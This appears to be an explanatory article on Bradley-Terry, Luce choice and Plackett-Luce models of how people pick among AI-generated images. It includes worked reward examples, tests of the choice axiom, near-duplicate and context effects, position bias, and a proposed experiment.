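# Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models of how people choose among generated images

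## Picking one generated image, and the Bradley-Terry model for two

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into pictures. Many generators return several pictures for one prompt and let the user pick the best. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models are statistical models of such choices. They assign each picture a hidden number, called its reward, and convert the rewards into probabilities, so that people are more likely to choose a picture the higher its reward is relative to the others'. The Bradley-Terry model covers a choice between two options, and the Plackett-Luce model covers complete rankings. A rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce covers a single choice from any number of options.

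Psychologists and statisticians developed these models long before image generators existed, to study things like food preferences and chess results. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted them. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats both as common ways to model which generated image people prefer, and uses the resulting rewards to steer a generator.

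### One prompt, four candidates

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, is the usual example. A user types a prompt and gets four images, according to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*. In the service's earlier years, all of this took place on the chat platform Discord, where a bot answered the command /imagine with a grid of four images and users could then "upscale" the ones they preferred, or request larger versions of them (*Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*, 2024). The four images are the candidate set, and the one the user keeps is the pick.

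Since much of this happened in a public channel, outsiders could collect the results. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded the channel's images and prompts and removed images that users had made from another image, leaving 4,692,751. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, use this dataset to illustrate human selection, because Midjourney makes four images, the user upscales one, and only upscaled images enter JourneyDB.

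The assumption that a user keeps one image from each grid is an idealisation. JourneyDB has 1,730,639 distinct prompts, or about 2.7 images per prompt. Repeated runs of the same prompt may explain some of the extra images, but users could also upscale two or three images from one grid. A bigger limitation arises if the dataset holds only the images users kept, because nobody can check a model of choice against it without the images they rejected.

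Midjourney still shows a grid of four images in 2026, but upscaling an image is weaker evidence that the user picked it than it used to be. Midjourney's *Upscalers* explains that the buttons U1 to U4 separate a favourite from the grid. Before version 5, they also enlarged the image and used up processing time from the user's subscription, but now they do neither. High-definition images in version 8.2 are already full size and cannot be enlarged, so a user can love one and never upscale it. The number of images also varies, and according to Midjourney's *Draft & Conversational Modes*, a single prompt in the quick "draft" mode produces 24 images in version 8.1, compared with four in version 7.

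Other products involve less choosing between competing images. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that OpenAI's generator can make up to eight consistent images from one prompt, which sounds more like a series than a set of alternatives. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports usage of more than 3 billion images a week and describes people refining an image through comments and successive edits. Someone who edits a single image until it looks right never picks from a set of candidates, so the models below don't directly describe what that person does.

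The simplest case has two candidates, and there is plenty of data for it that records the rejected image as well as the chosen one. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of over 500,000 examples from a web page where people wrote prompts and compared the resulting images in pairs. In its *V7 Rating Party*, Midjourney also asked its users to look at two images at a time and select the more beautiful one.

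### From odds to rewards

When people compare two images, A and B, generated from the same prompt, the probability that A beats B is the long-run fraction of comparisons in which they choose A. This definition leaves open where the randomness comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the usual interpretation, in which each person's answer is fixed and the randomness comes from which person the researcher draws. They add that the same formula for this probability follows if the randomness is in the act of judging.

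Odds are another way to write a probability. If A wins with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25, the odds of A over B are 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every image x has a positive number v(x), its choice weight, and that the odds of x over y are v(x) / v(y). The two probabilities must sum to 1, so

P(x beats y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

This is the ratio form. The reward r(x) is the same information on a different scale: v(x) = e^r(x), where e is the constant 2.718. A reward can be any number, negative ones included, and the exponential makes the weight positive. Putting this into the ratio form and dividing top and bottom by e^r(x) yields the logistic form:

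P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The probability that a person chooses x over y is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve as r(x) increases relative to r(y). The log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are r(x) − r(y).

In this example, images A, B, C and D have rewards 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. The last three columns show how often the image in each row beats the image named at the top of the column.

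| Image | Reward | Choice weight | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.718 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.649 | | 0.622 | 0.818 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | | | 0.731 |
| D | −1 | 0.368 | | | |

The probability that people choose A over B is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.649) = 0.622. So they choose B, the image with the lower reward, in about 38 comparisons out of 100. They choose even D over A about 12 times in 100.

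A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, because only differences in reward matter and both pairs are half a unit apart. Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies every choice weight by e^10, which cancels in the ratio. The zero point is therefore a convention, and C's reward of 0 doesn't mean that C is worthless, or even mediocre. Rewards also can't be compared across prompts if people only ever compare images for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues write the reward as a function of the image and the prompt together, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the probabilities of those choices. Doubling all four rewards, however, would widen the differences and raise A's chance against B from 0.622 to 0.731, a change we could detect from people's choices.

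### The cycle condition

Log odds add along a chain of comparisons. If A's log odds over B are 0.5 and B's over D are 1.5, A's over D must be 2. The odds themselves multiply, so A's odds over D are 1.649 times 4.482, or about 7.39. A researcher who has measured the first two pairs can therefore predict the third without testing it.

Closing the chain into a loop turns this into a test. For any three images x, y and z, multiply the odds of x over y, of y over z, and of z over x:

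(v(x) / v(y)) × (v(y) / v(z)) × (v(z) / v(x)) = 1.

Every weight appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the product is 1 whatever the rewards are. Conversely, if every triple of images passes the test and no image beats another every time, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. To see this, fix one image C and define the reward of each other image as its measured log odds over C. The cycle condition then implies that the log odds of x over y equal r(x) − r(y), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Four images form four triples, but if any three of them pass, the fourth does too.

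The Bradley-Terry model requires more than a consistent order. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes three grades of stochastic transitivity. Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time. Weak transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires x to beat z with at least the smaller of those two probabilities, and strong transitivity requires at least the larger. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies strong transitivity, but data can be strongly transitive without fitting the model.

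Suppose A beats B with probability 0.622 and B beats C with 0.622, but A beats C with only 0.65, where the model requires 0.731. The odds around the loop then multiply to about 1.46 rather than 1. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits any set of pairwise scores into a linear part, which comes from one number per item, and a cyclic part, which runs around loops. Preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive, as these do. With log odds as the scores, the cyclic part here is 0.127 on each of the three pairs, and the linear part puts neighbouring images 0.373 apart. The rewards that come closest on the log-odds scale therefore get the order right but all the probabilities somewhat wrong, predicting 0.592 for A against B and 0.678 for A against C.

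### Three images, each best at something

A harder case has no order to recover. Let three new images, P, Q and R, answer one prompt. P follows the prompt most closely, Q has the most believable anatomy, and R has the best style. Rank them on each attribute, with 3 for the best:

| Image | Prompt fidelity | Anatomy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

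Someone who favours whichever of two images is better on more attributes can prefer image P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. If they choose the favoured image 70% of the time in each pair, the three odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model the product must be 1, so no set of rewards can reproduce these choices. By symmetry, the closest fit gives all three images the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for each image in every pair.

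The cycle arises because the rule of comparison lets the deciding attribute change from pair to pair. Having several attributes is not enough to cause it. If the same person added up the scores instead, each image would total 6, and any fixed weighting of the attributes would also give one number per image, which could serve as a reward. Cattelan likewise writes that choices can be systematically intransitive when objects have more than one aspect and different aspects prevail in different comparisons.

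There is little evidence on whether people really choose among images this way. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) contains datasets made up entirely of cycles, with 216 to 363 instances each, but it builds those cycles from written answers that already had separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities, using a chosen quality to decide each link. This shows that ratings on several attributes can be combined into cycles, but not that anyone's overall preferences would form one.

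There seems to be no published rate of cycles among single images for one prompt. The closest evidence is in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), which uses human pairwise judgments of text-to-image generators from GenAI-Bench. These judgments violate some structural assumptions but still have a Condorcet winner, meaning one generator that beats every other head to head. However, they compare whole generators rather than single images, and there could still be cycles among the generators below the winner.

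Counting loops of three judgments (circular triads) in raw data would be a poor way to measure how often preferences are cyclic, because chance alone produces many of them. If choices among A, B and C fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and each pair is judged once, the loop "A over B, B over C, C over A" has probability 0.622 × 0.622 × 0.269, or 0.104. The reverse loop has probability 0.378 × 0.378 × 0.731, also 0.104. So about a fifth of such triples would look circular even without any cyclic preference.

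The two numbers agree because the cycle condition holds exactly when both directions of a loop are equally likely. For P, Q and R, the directions have probabilities 0.343 and 0.027. Over repeated judgments of the same three images, a real cycle would therefore show up as one direction occurring more often than the other.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most observed cycles are noise, since removing them improved results in selecting answers, ranking models and training. This may well be right, but the argument is weak, because a method that needs a ranking is likely to work better on data without cycles whether or not the cycles were noise.

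### Thurstone's model, and where the noise comes from

The Bradley-Terry model and the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 are both random utility models. In these models, a person forms an impression of each option, called its utility, which equals the reward plus random noise, and picks the option with the highest utility. The two models differ in the distribution of the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model results if the noise is independent from image to image and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side, because the difference between two such noises follows the logistic curve.

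For pairs, the choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model hardly matters. After a change of scale, their curves always differ by less than 0.01. Along a chain of comparisons, Bradley-Terry adds log odds, while Thurstone's model adds reward gaps read off the normal curve. If the probability is 0.622 for both A over B and B over C, Bradley-Terry predicts 0.7311 for A over C and Thurstone's model predicts 0.7337. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take roughly 29,000 judgments of A against C. Sun, Shen and Ton attribute the preference for the logistic version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. Strong stochastic transitivity holds in both models, so a real cycle like the one through P, Q and R would count equally against both.

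The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at an equivalent model in 1952, in a paper on ranking by paired comparison, and for a long time Zermelo got no credit. The model suits chess because each player has many games against many opponents, which is enough data to estimate the ratings well, whereas a newly generated image may be compared with only one other image, and only once.

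### When neither image wins

The two-option formula doesn't allow ties, but real comparisons produce them. Pick-a-Pic let people mark a tie. Midjourney's rating page had a "skip" button for anyone unsure which image was better. The company later replaced the one-against-one comparisons in its personalization tool with a scrolling list of images, partly because the old format could make users anxious, according to Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates*.

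An analyst can discard ties, count each as half a win for both images, or extend the model to include them. A random utility model can be extended by assuming that a person declares a tie whenever the two utilities differ by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, A beats B with probability 0.525, B beats A with probability 0.289, and they tie with probability 0.186. The probability of a tie is 0.197 for two equally good images and 0.085 for A against D.

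This also shows how much error the shortcuts introduce. The true gap between A and B is 0.5. Dropping the ties leaves A with 64.5% of the decided comparisons and an apparent gap of 0.60, while splitting them gives 0.48, which is much closer. These estimates assume that a tie means "too close to call". If someone presses "skip" because the two images are good in different ways, as P and Q are, the skip may not mean that.

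Ties also complicate the search for cycles. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith measured inconsistency by counting circular triads. Four items can have at most two such triads when there are no ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to ties, which raises the maximum for four items to four. Someone who ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C breaks the rule that indifference should carry over from pair to pair. But such a triad is not evidence against a reward, because two gaps below the threshold can easily add up to one above it.

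### The claims that come with four images

The pair formula isn't enough when a person chooses among four images. Ferbach and colleagues need a formula for the whole set because they study curation, the practice of keeping only picked images as training data for a later generator. They write that human preferences are usually modeled with the Luce choice rule, in which "the human is modeled as a rational Bayesian subject". The Bradley-Terry model uses an underlying reward function to give the probability that one image beats another. Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, extends the formula to K images.

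That makes three claims about the person choosing from the grid: that one reward function explains their picks, that adding C and D doesn't change the odds between A and B, and that the person is a rational Bayesian, someone who holds degrees of belief and revises them by the laws of probability. The pair formula requires only the first claim, and P, Q and R show how even that one could fail.

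## Luce's choice axiom, from two images to many

Luce set out his choice axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). The axiom extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets of images by keeping the odds between any two images constant. If a user who sees only A and B picks A 1.649 times as often as B, the same ratio should hold when C and D are added. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding C and D can still reduce how often the user picks A and B, but it must reduce both by the same proportion.

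### The axiom and its proviso

Write P(x | S) for the probability that the user picks image x from the candidate set S, and P(R | S) for the probability that the pick falls somewhere in a smaller group R. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, restates Luce's axiom for a set T in which no image beats another every time. For any group R inside a larger group S inside T,

P(R | T) = P(R | S) × P(S | T).

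So the user has the same chance of picking a given image in S whether they pick from T directly or first narrow T down to S and then pick from S. In the running example, the chance that the pick from all four images is either A or B is 0.761, and the chance of picking A from {A, B} is 0.622. The chance of picking A from all four is the product, 0.474.

Luce added a proviso for pair probabilities of 0 or 1. If image x never beats some image y in T, the user's choice from T is the same as if x weren't there:

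P(R | T) = P(R without x | T without x).

The product formula can't handle such cases by itself. Suppose D never beats A, D sometimes beats C, and C sometimes beats A. For the set {A, C, D}, taking S = {A, D} gives D no chance of being picked. Taking S = {C, D} then gives C no chance either. Since D sometimes beats C, D's probability can be zero only if the total probability of C and D is zero. But taking S = {A, C} gives C some chance, because C sometimes beats A. Removing D first avoids the contradiction.

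Choice weights are positive, so a model with rewards never predicts a probability of 0. Real data often contain zero counts, though, and Horan notes that Luce pointed to small samples as a possible reason. A beats D with probability 0.881, so there is a 28% chance that D never wins in ten comparisons, which makes a zero count weak evidence that D can't win.

### From the axiom to choice weights

Assume from here on that no image in T beats another every time. The axiom then yields the weights in four steps.

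1. Every image has some chance of a pick. For any x and y in T, the axiom gives P(x | T) = P(x | {x, y}) × P({x, y} | T). If P(x | T) were 0, then P({x, y} | T) would have to be 0, since x sometimes beats y. So P(y | T) would be 0 too. The same argument works for every y, which would leave no image with any chance, but the probabilities must sum to 1.
2. The odds carry over from pairs to larger sets. Write the same equation for y and divide one by the other. The factor P({x, y} | T) cancels, leaving P(x | T) / P(y | T) = P(x | {x, y}) / P(y | {x, y}).
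3. The probabilities in T can serve as weights. Let v(x) = P(x | T). For any set S inside T that contains x, the axiom gives P(x | T) = P(x | S) × P(S | T), and therefore P(x | S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over all y in S).
4. The weights are unique up to a common factor. If other weights w also work, then w(x) / w(y) and v(x) / v(y) both equal the odds of x over y in a pair. So w(x) / v(x) is the same number for every image.

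Step 3 is the K-way Luce rule, under which the user picks an image from K with probability equal to its choice weight divided by the sum of all K weights. The common factor in step 4 corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, which the model for pairs also allows. The argument also works in reverse. If the rule holds, P(R | S) × P(S | T) is the weight of R over the weight of S, times the weight of S over the weight of T, and the weight of S cancels, leaving the weight of R over the weight of T.

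A shorter proof starts from constant odds. De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, take as their axiom that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options. Every other image's probability is then its odds against x times P(x | S). These probabilities and P(x | S) sum to 1, so solving for P(x | S) gives the K-way rule.

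### One reference image for all the others

The set T in this proof has to contain every image of interest, and nobody can show a user every image that a generator could produce. The solution is to measure every image against one reference image, c, as with the rewards for pairs:

v(x) = P(x | {x, c}) / P(c | {x, c}).

The reference c gets weight 1, as C does in the running example. If c is added to any candidate set S, step 2 implies that the odds of each image x over c are the same as in a pair, so they equal v(x). By step 3, the K-way rule with these weights also holds for S without c. The researcher therefore needs only pair comparisons against c and never has to show c together with S.

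If an image always beats c, its odds against c are infinite and this definition fails. In the version of Luce's theorem that Horan gives, a researcher can instead connect that image to c through a chain of others, in which no neighbouring pair has a certain winner, and multiply the odds along the chain. A middling image is also a better reference than a superb or terrible one, because lopsided odds take many comparisons to measure.

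### The running example with four images

The four weights sum to 5.735. Dividing each by the total gives the last column below.

| Image | Choice weight | From A and B | From A, B and C | From all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.718 | 0.6225 | 0.5065 | 0.4740 |
| B | 1.649 | 0.3775 | 0.3072 | 0.2875 |
| C | 1.000 | | 0.1863 | 0.1744 |
| D | 0.368 | | | 0.0641 |

A is the best image, but the user picks it less than half the time. The odds of A over B are 1.649 in every column. When D joins the other three, each of them loses 6.4% of its previous probability, so A loses the most in absolute terms and C the least. The rule doesn't account for what D looks like, so D would take the same proportion from A, B and C even if it were a slightly botched version of C.

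### Why pair choices don't settle the matter

Without Luce's choice axiom, a researcher cannot infer the K-way rule from a good fit to pairs, because a user can follow the Bradley-Terry model in every pair and still break the rule when choosing among three images.

The fractions are simpler if A has weight 2 and B and C each have weight 1. The user compares A with B, then compares the winner with C. A has to win twice, so the user keeps it with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. B beats A with probability 1/3 and then beats C with probability 1/2, so the user keeps B with probability 1/6. C gets the remaining 7/18. Under the axiom, the probabilities for A, B and C would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. B and C have equal weights, but the user keeps C more than twice as often because C only has to win once.

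If the user goes through the running example in this way, in the order A, B, C, D, the probabilities of picking each image are 0.401, 0.192, 0.227 and 0.180. D's share is almost three times what the K-way rule predicts, and an analyst who fitted the rule to these picks would conclude that C is better than B. Shuffling the order hides most of the discrepancy. With weights 2, 1 and 1 and a random order, A's share is 14/27, or 0.519, which would be hard to distinguish from the rule's prediction of 0.5 without a lot of data.

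It isn't clear whether people pick images like this. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people across 1,800 choices between two generated images. Choices took 11 seconds on average, and people looked back and forth more often when they were unsure (0.38 times a second) than when they were confident (0.31). People therefore seem to choose by comparing the images. But because the study used only two images at a time, it can't show whether someone choosing among four would weigh them all together or compare each one with their favourite so far.

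Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, studied random utility models in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Several noise distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry formula exactly for pairs, but only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's rule for three options.

Yellott also discusses a model by Dawkins in which each option has a threshold, lower for better options. The chooser's level of excitation varies at random, and the chooser picks at random among the options whose thresholds are below that level. Dawkins's model, Luce's and Thurstone's all fitted Dawkins's pair data very well. With three options, however, the worst one's probability under Dawkins's model doesn't depend on how good the middle one is. Suppose C beats A with probability 0.269 and a third image is added.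 Under the K-way rule, C's probability is 0.155 if the third image is as good as A and 0.212 if it is as good as C. Under Dawkins's model, it is 0.179 in both cases.

### Near-duplicates

When all the candidates come from one prompt, some may look almost the same. Suppose three are nearly identical blue-toned castles, the fourth is a red castle, and the user likes all four equally. The K-way rule gives each image a probability of 1/4, so the probability of picking a blue castle is 3/4. But a user who cares about color and barely notices the differences among the blue castles is really choosing between blue and red, so a probability of 1/2 for blue seems right.

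The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a person choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The person chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. The weights are then 3, 2 and 2, so under the axiom the probability of choosing the Debussy from all three is only 3/7. Someone who prefers the Debussy would therefore choose Beethoven more often than not, simply because there are two recordings of it.

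Daniel McFadden, another economist, later used a version with buses that became the standard one. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the blue bus gives commuters no new reason to stop driving.

The same reversal can happen with generated images. In a pair, people choose A over B with probability 0.622. If the generator returns A along with three near-copies of B, the K-way rule gives A a probability of only 0.355 and the copies a combined 0.645. In curation, if users like every look equally, the rule predicts that each look is as common among the picks as among the candidates, so blue castles still make up 3/4 of the picks. If users choose between looks instead, the rarer look makes up a larger share of the picks than of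 the candidates.

Duplicates are a problem for the axiom only when some options have more copies than others, as one would expect if a generator favours one composition. Yellott imagines a person choosing between coffee, tea and milk, then facing k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases, and under the K-way rule it is. He shows that among random utility models with independent noise, only the one equivalent to Luce's axiom has this property for every k.

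The figure of 1/2 may also be wrong for real images. Near-copies from a generator can differ in small ways that matter, such as a hand with six fingers. A user who looks closely at three blue castles has three chances to find one without flaws. This gives that look an advantage, so the true figure may well lie between 1/2 and 3/4.

### Rules that allow for similarity

One fix is to let the noise in people's impressions be correlated. Koyejo points out in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models* that the standard logistic models don't capture these correlations, but a joint distribution over the noise would. If a user is in the mood for blue today, the utilities of all three blue castles rise together. If the copies share all their noise, they count as a single option.

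The nested logit model, which McFadden helped develop, is a convenient version of this idea. The analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and sets a number λ between 0 and 1 that is smaller the more the options in a nest resemble each other. A nest's weight is

(sum of v(y)^(1/λ) over the options y in the nest)^λ.

The K-way rule then applies twice, first to the choice between nests, using these nest weights, and then to the choice within the chosen nest, using v(y)^(1/λ). Three equally good copies with weight 1 each have a nest weight of 3^λ, and the image on its own has a nest weight of 1. The copies' total probability is 0.75 if λ = 1, which is Luce's rule, and 0.634 if λ = 0.5. It approaches 0.5 as λ falls towards 0. But the analyst has to choose the nests beforehand, and four castles could be grouped by colour, viewpoint or style.

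Amos Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) describes choice as a process of elimination. Each option has a set of aspects, and each aspect has its own importance. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be selected, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice. If "blue" and "red" are equally important and nothing else matters much, the chooser selects blue half the time and then picks one of the three blue castles by some minor detail. When no two options share an aspect, the process gives the same probabilities as Luce's rule.

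Bobu and colleagues proposed a direct correction in *LESS is More* (2020), for robots that learn from human behaviour. It reduces the weight of an option that has many similar options around it. A simple version divides each image's weight by its total similarity to all the images in the set, including itself. If the three copies count as identical, each one's weight falls to 1/3 and the probability of choosing one of them is 1/2 in total. If their similarity to one another is 0.8, that probability is 0.536.

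All such corrections depend on how one measures similarity, and people don't apply a single measure. In the six studies of *Similarity in Context*, Urminsky distinguished similarity of composition from similarity of theme and found that people shift between them over time and with other cues. The shift affected which of two options lost share when a third appeared between them. A similarity score computed from pixels could therefore mark the wrong candidate images as duplicates.

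*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) estimates the effects of context from the choices themselves, so it doesn't require a similarity measure. In its model, each option in a set can raise or lower the utility of each other option by a different amount. Luce's rule is a special case of this model. The model has a parameter for every ordered pair of options, which is a lot to estimate for images that appear in only one candidate set.

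### What experiments show about context

Near-duplicates are an example of what psychologists call the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. The attraction and compromise effects also violate the axiom. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is similar to an existing one but slightly worse makes the existing one more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle choice between two extremes.

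The evidence closest to images comes from *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013), which tested all three effects with plain black rectangles. Students saw three rectangles at a time and chose the one they thought had the largest area. Two of them, X and Y, had the same area but different shapes, one wider and the other taller. The third was a decoy, which in the attraction experiment was slightly smaller and close in shape to either X or Y. Each student did 720 trials, a quarter of which had an obvious right answer to check that the student was paying attention.

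The decoy with the largest effect was worse than its neighbour on the dimension where the neighbour was already weaker. When this decoy was next to one rectangle, students chose that rectangle 56% of the time and the other 41%. When it was next to the other rectangle, they chose that one 51% of the time and the first 45%. Students chose the decoy itself 3 or 4% of the time. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one rectangle over the other should be the same in both versions, but moving the decoy changed them by a factor of about 1.5 and reversed which rectangle was more popular.

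| Effect | Students analysed | Share showing the effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction (strongest decoy) | 49 | 69% | below 0.001 |
| Similarity | 62 | 69% | 0.006 |
| Compromise | 59 | 66% | 0.054 |

The compromise effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and one type of attraction decoy had no clear effect (p = 0.262). The similarity result is more convincing than Tversky's 1972 test with visual stimuli, in which only three of eight people showed the effect. Six of eight showed it when choosing among scholarship candidates, and all eight did when choosing among gambles.

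These effects contradict any model, including Luce's, in which each option has a fixed strength and the chance of choosing an option rises with its own strength and falls with that of its rivals. X was chosen more often with the decoy near X than with the decoy near Y, so the decoy near X must be the weaker rival. But Y was chosen less often with the decoy near X, so that decoy must be the stronger one. As Trueblood et al. point out, it can't be both. So no set of fixed rewards can reproduce this pattern, whether or not the model exponentiates them.

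However, the experiments always used three rectangles, so they don't show whether a decoy can raise an option's share above what it gets in a pair. Such an increase would violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be picked. That would be a more serious failure because every random utility model satisfies regularity, including those with correlated noise. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* works out how the three effects relate to regularity and similar conditions.

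It's unclear how far these results apply to picking a favourite picture, since the rectangle task, unlike liking, has a correct answer in principle. Some consumer researchers also argue that the attraction effect depends on stylised descriptions, and doubt that it survives when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room's quality from a photo. In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth write that researchers have found these effects in many settings and species, but that small changes to an experiment can disturb them. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) adds that rearranging the options on the screen can cancel or reverse the effects, and explains this through attention. In simulations, spending more time comparing options that are more alike is enough to produce all three effects.

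In a grid of generated images, a near-duplicate can hurt or help the image it resembles. An equally good copy of A should split A's picks, while a copy with a mangled hand might make A look better by comparison.

### Position in the grid

The K-way rule has no term for an image's position. Models of image choice often leave position out deliberately. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) assumes that users select what they prefer from sets of generated images, while acknowledging that position could also bias their choices.

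With two images, position may not matter much. In the eye-tracking experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which randomised the sides, participants chose the left image 50.1% of the time. When people compared two written answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference by position, but the answers shown second may have come from stronger models more often.

*The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) found a position bias when people chose from larger grids, though they were judging similarity rather than liking. Its 30 reviewers selected the pictures of the sky most similar to a reference picture, from 15 candidates at a time in one phase, then from 6, and finally from 3 that were all very similar to the reference. The candidates were in random order, yet reviewers favoured those placed closer to the reference on the page. The bias was strongest in the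 phase with three candidates, which were often hard to tell apart. The paper suggests that reviewers relied on position when no candidate seemed better than another. If so, position would matter most for near-duplicates, which already cause problems for the axiom.

*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) estimates that the top-left cell of a travel site's product grid gets the most attention, but the estimates rely on a language model's judgments of the products. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had the AI model Qwen choose among images for 300 prompts. Qwen chose the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions, and it changed its choice on 54% of prompts when the order changed. This is a good reason not to substitute such a model for people when testing the axiom.

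Shuffling the images removes most of the error that position causes in estimated rewards. Suppose A's true probability of beating B is 0.622, and being shown first doubles an image's weight. A then wins with probability 0.767 when it is shown first and 0.452 when B is. The average is 0.610, which is close to the true value but slightly nearer to 0.5.

### A direct test on generated images

There seems to be no published test of Luce's axiom on people's choices among generated images, and the existing data are poorly suited to one. *Human Preference Score* (2023) collected 98,807 images from 25,205 prompts on a Discord channel where users sent a prompt, got several images and picked one to refine. The data include the images users turned down. But testing the axiom requires the same two images to appear in different sets, and a set generated for one user's prompt normally appears only once.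 Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, work out what Luce's rule implies when a researcher observes only some of the possible sets, so a test doesn't need every combination, but choices from sets with no images in common can't contradict each other.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges of written answers, using a design that would also suit people and images. It compares the preference between A and B in the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, keeping A and B in the same positions. With people and images, the third image could be a near-copy of A in one set and a near-copy of B in the other. The axiom predicts the same odds between A and B in both sets. If people instead choose between looks, and like A and B equally, the odds of A over B should be 1 to 2 when the third image copies A and 2 to 1 when it copies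 B.

About 50 picks per set would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. An effect the size of the one with the rectangles would take about 350 per set. Luce thought a reliable test of his axiom would need large samples, but an online study could easily collect this many picks.

A second version of the test could use copies with a visible flaw, to see whether the attraction effect reverses the result. Also showing A and B as a pair would reveal any violation of regularity. The study would need to use many prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd pair of images, and shuffle the positions across participants. Each participant should also see both kinds of set, spaced out among other prompts, because a group with mixed tastes can break the axiom even if every member obeys it.

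## The Plackett-Luce model of rankings, and what a single pick reveals

The K-way Luce rule describes a single pick, but some studies ask people to rank all the candidates. The Plackett-Luce model, which the statistician R. L. Plackett published in 1975, treats such a ranking as a series of picks. The user picks a favourite from the K images, then a favourite from the remaining K − 1, and continues until one image is left. The Luce rule gives the probability of each pick from the images that remain.

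### Ranking as repeated picking

Let x1 be the image the user ranks first, x2 the second, and so on down to xK. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of the picks:

P(x1, x2, …, xK) = v(x1) / (v(x1) + … + v(xK)) × v(x2) / (v(x2) + … + v(xK)) × … × v(xK−1) / (v(xK−1) + v(xK)).

The last image needs no factor because it is the only one left. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C, D takes three picks.

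| Stage | Images left | Pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 2.718 / 5.735 = 0.474 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 1.649 / 3.017 = 0.547 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 1.000 / 1.368 = 0.731 |

The product is 0.189. This ranking is the most probable of the 24, yet the user produces it less than one time in five. Swapping A and B gives a ranking with probability 0.140, and the reverse ranking, D, C, B, A, has probability 0.0045.

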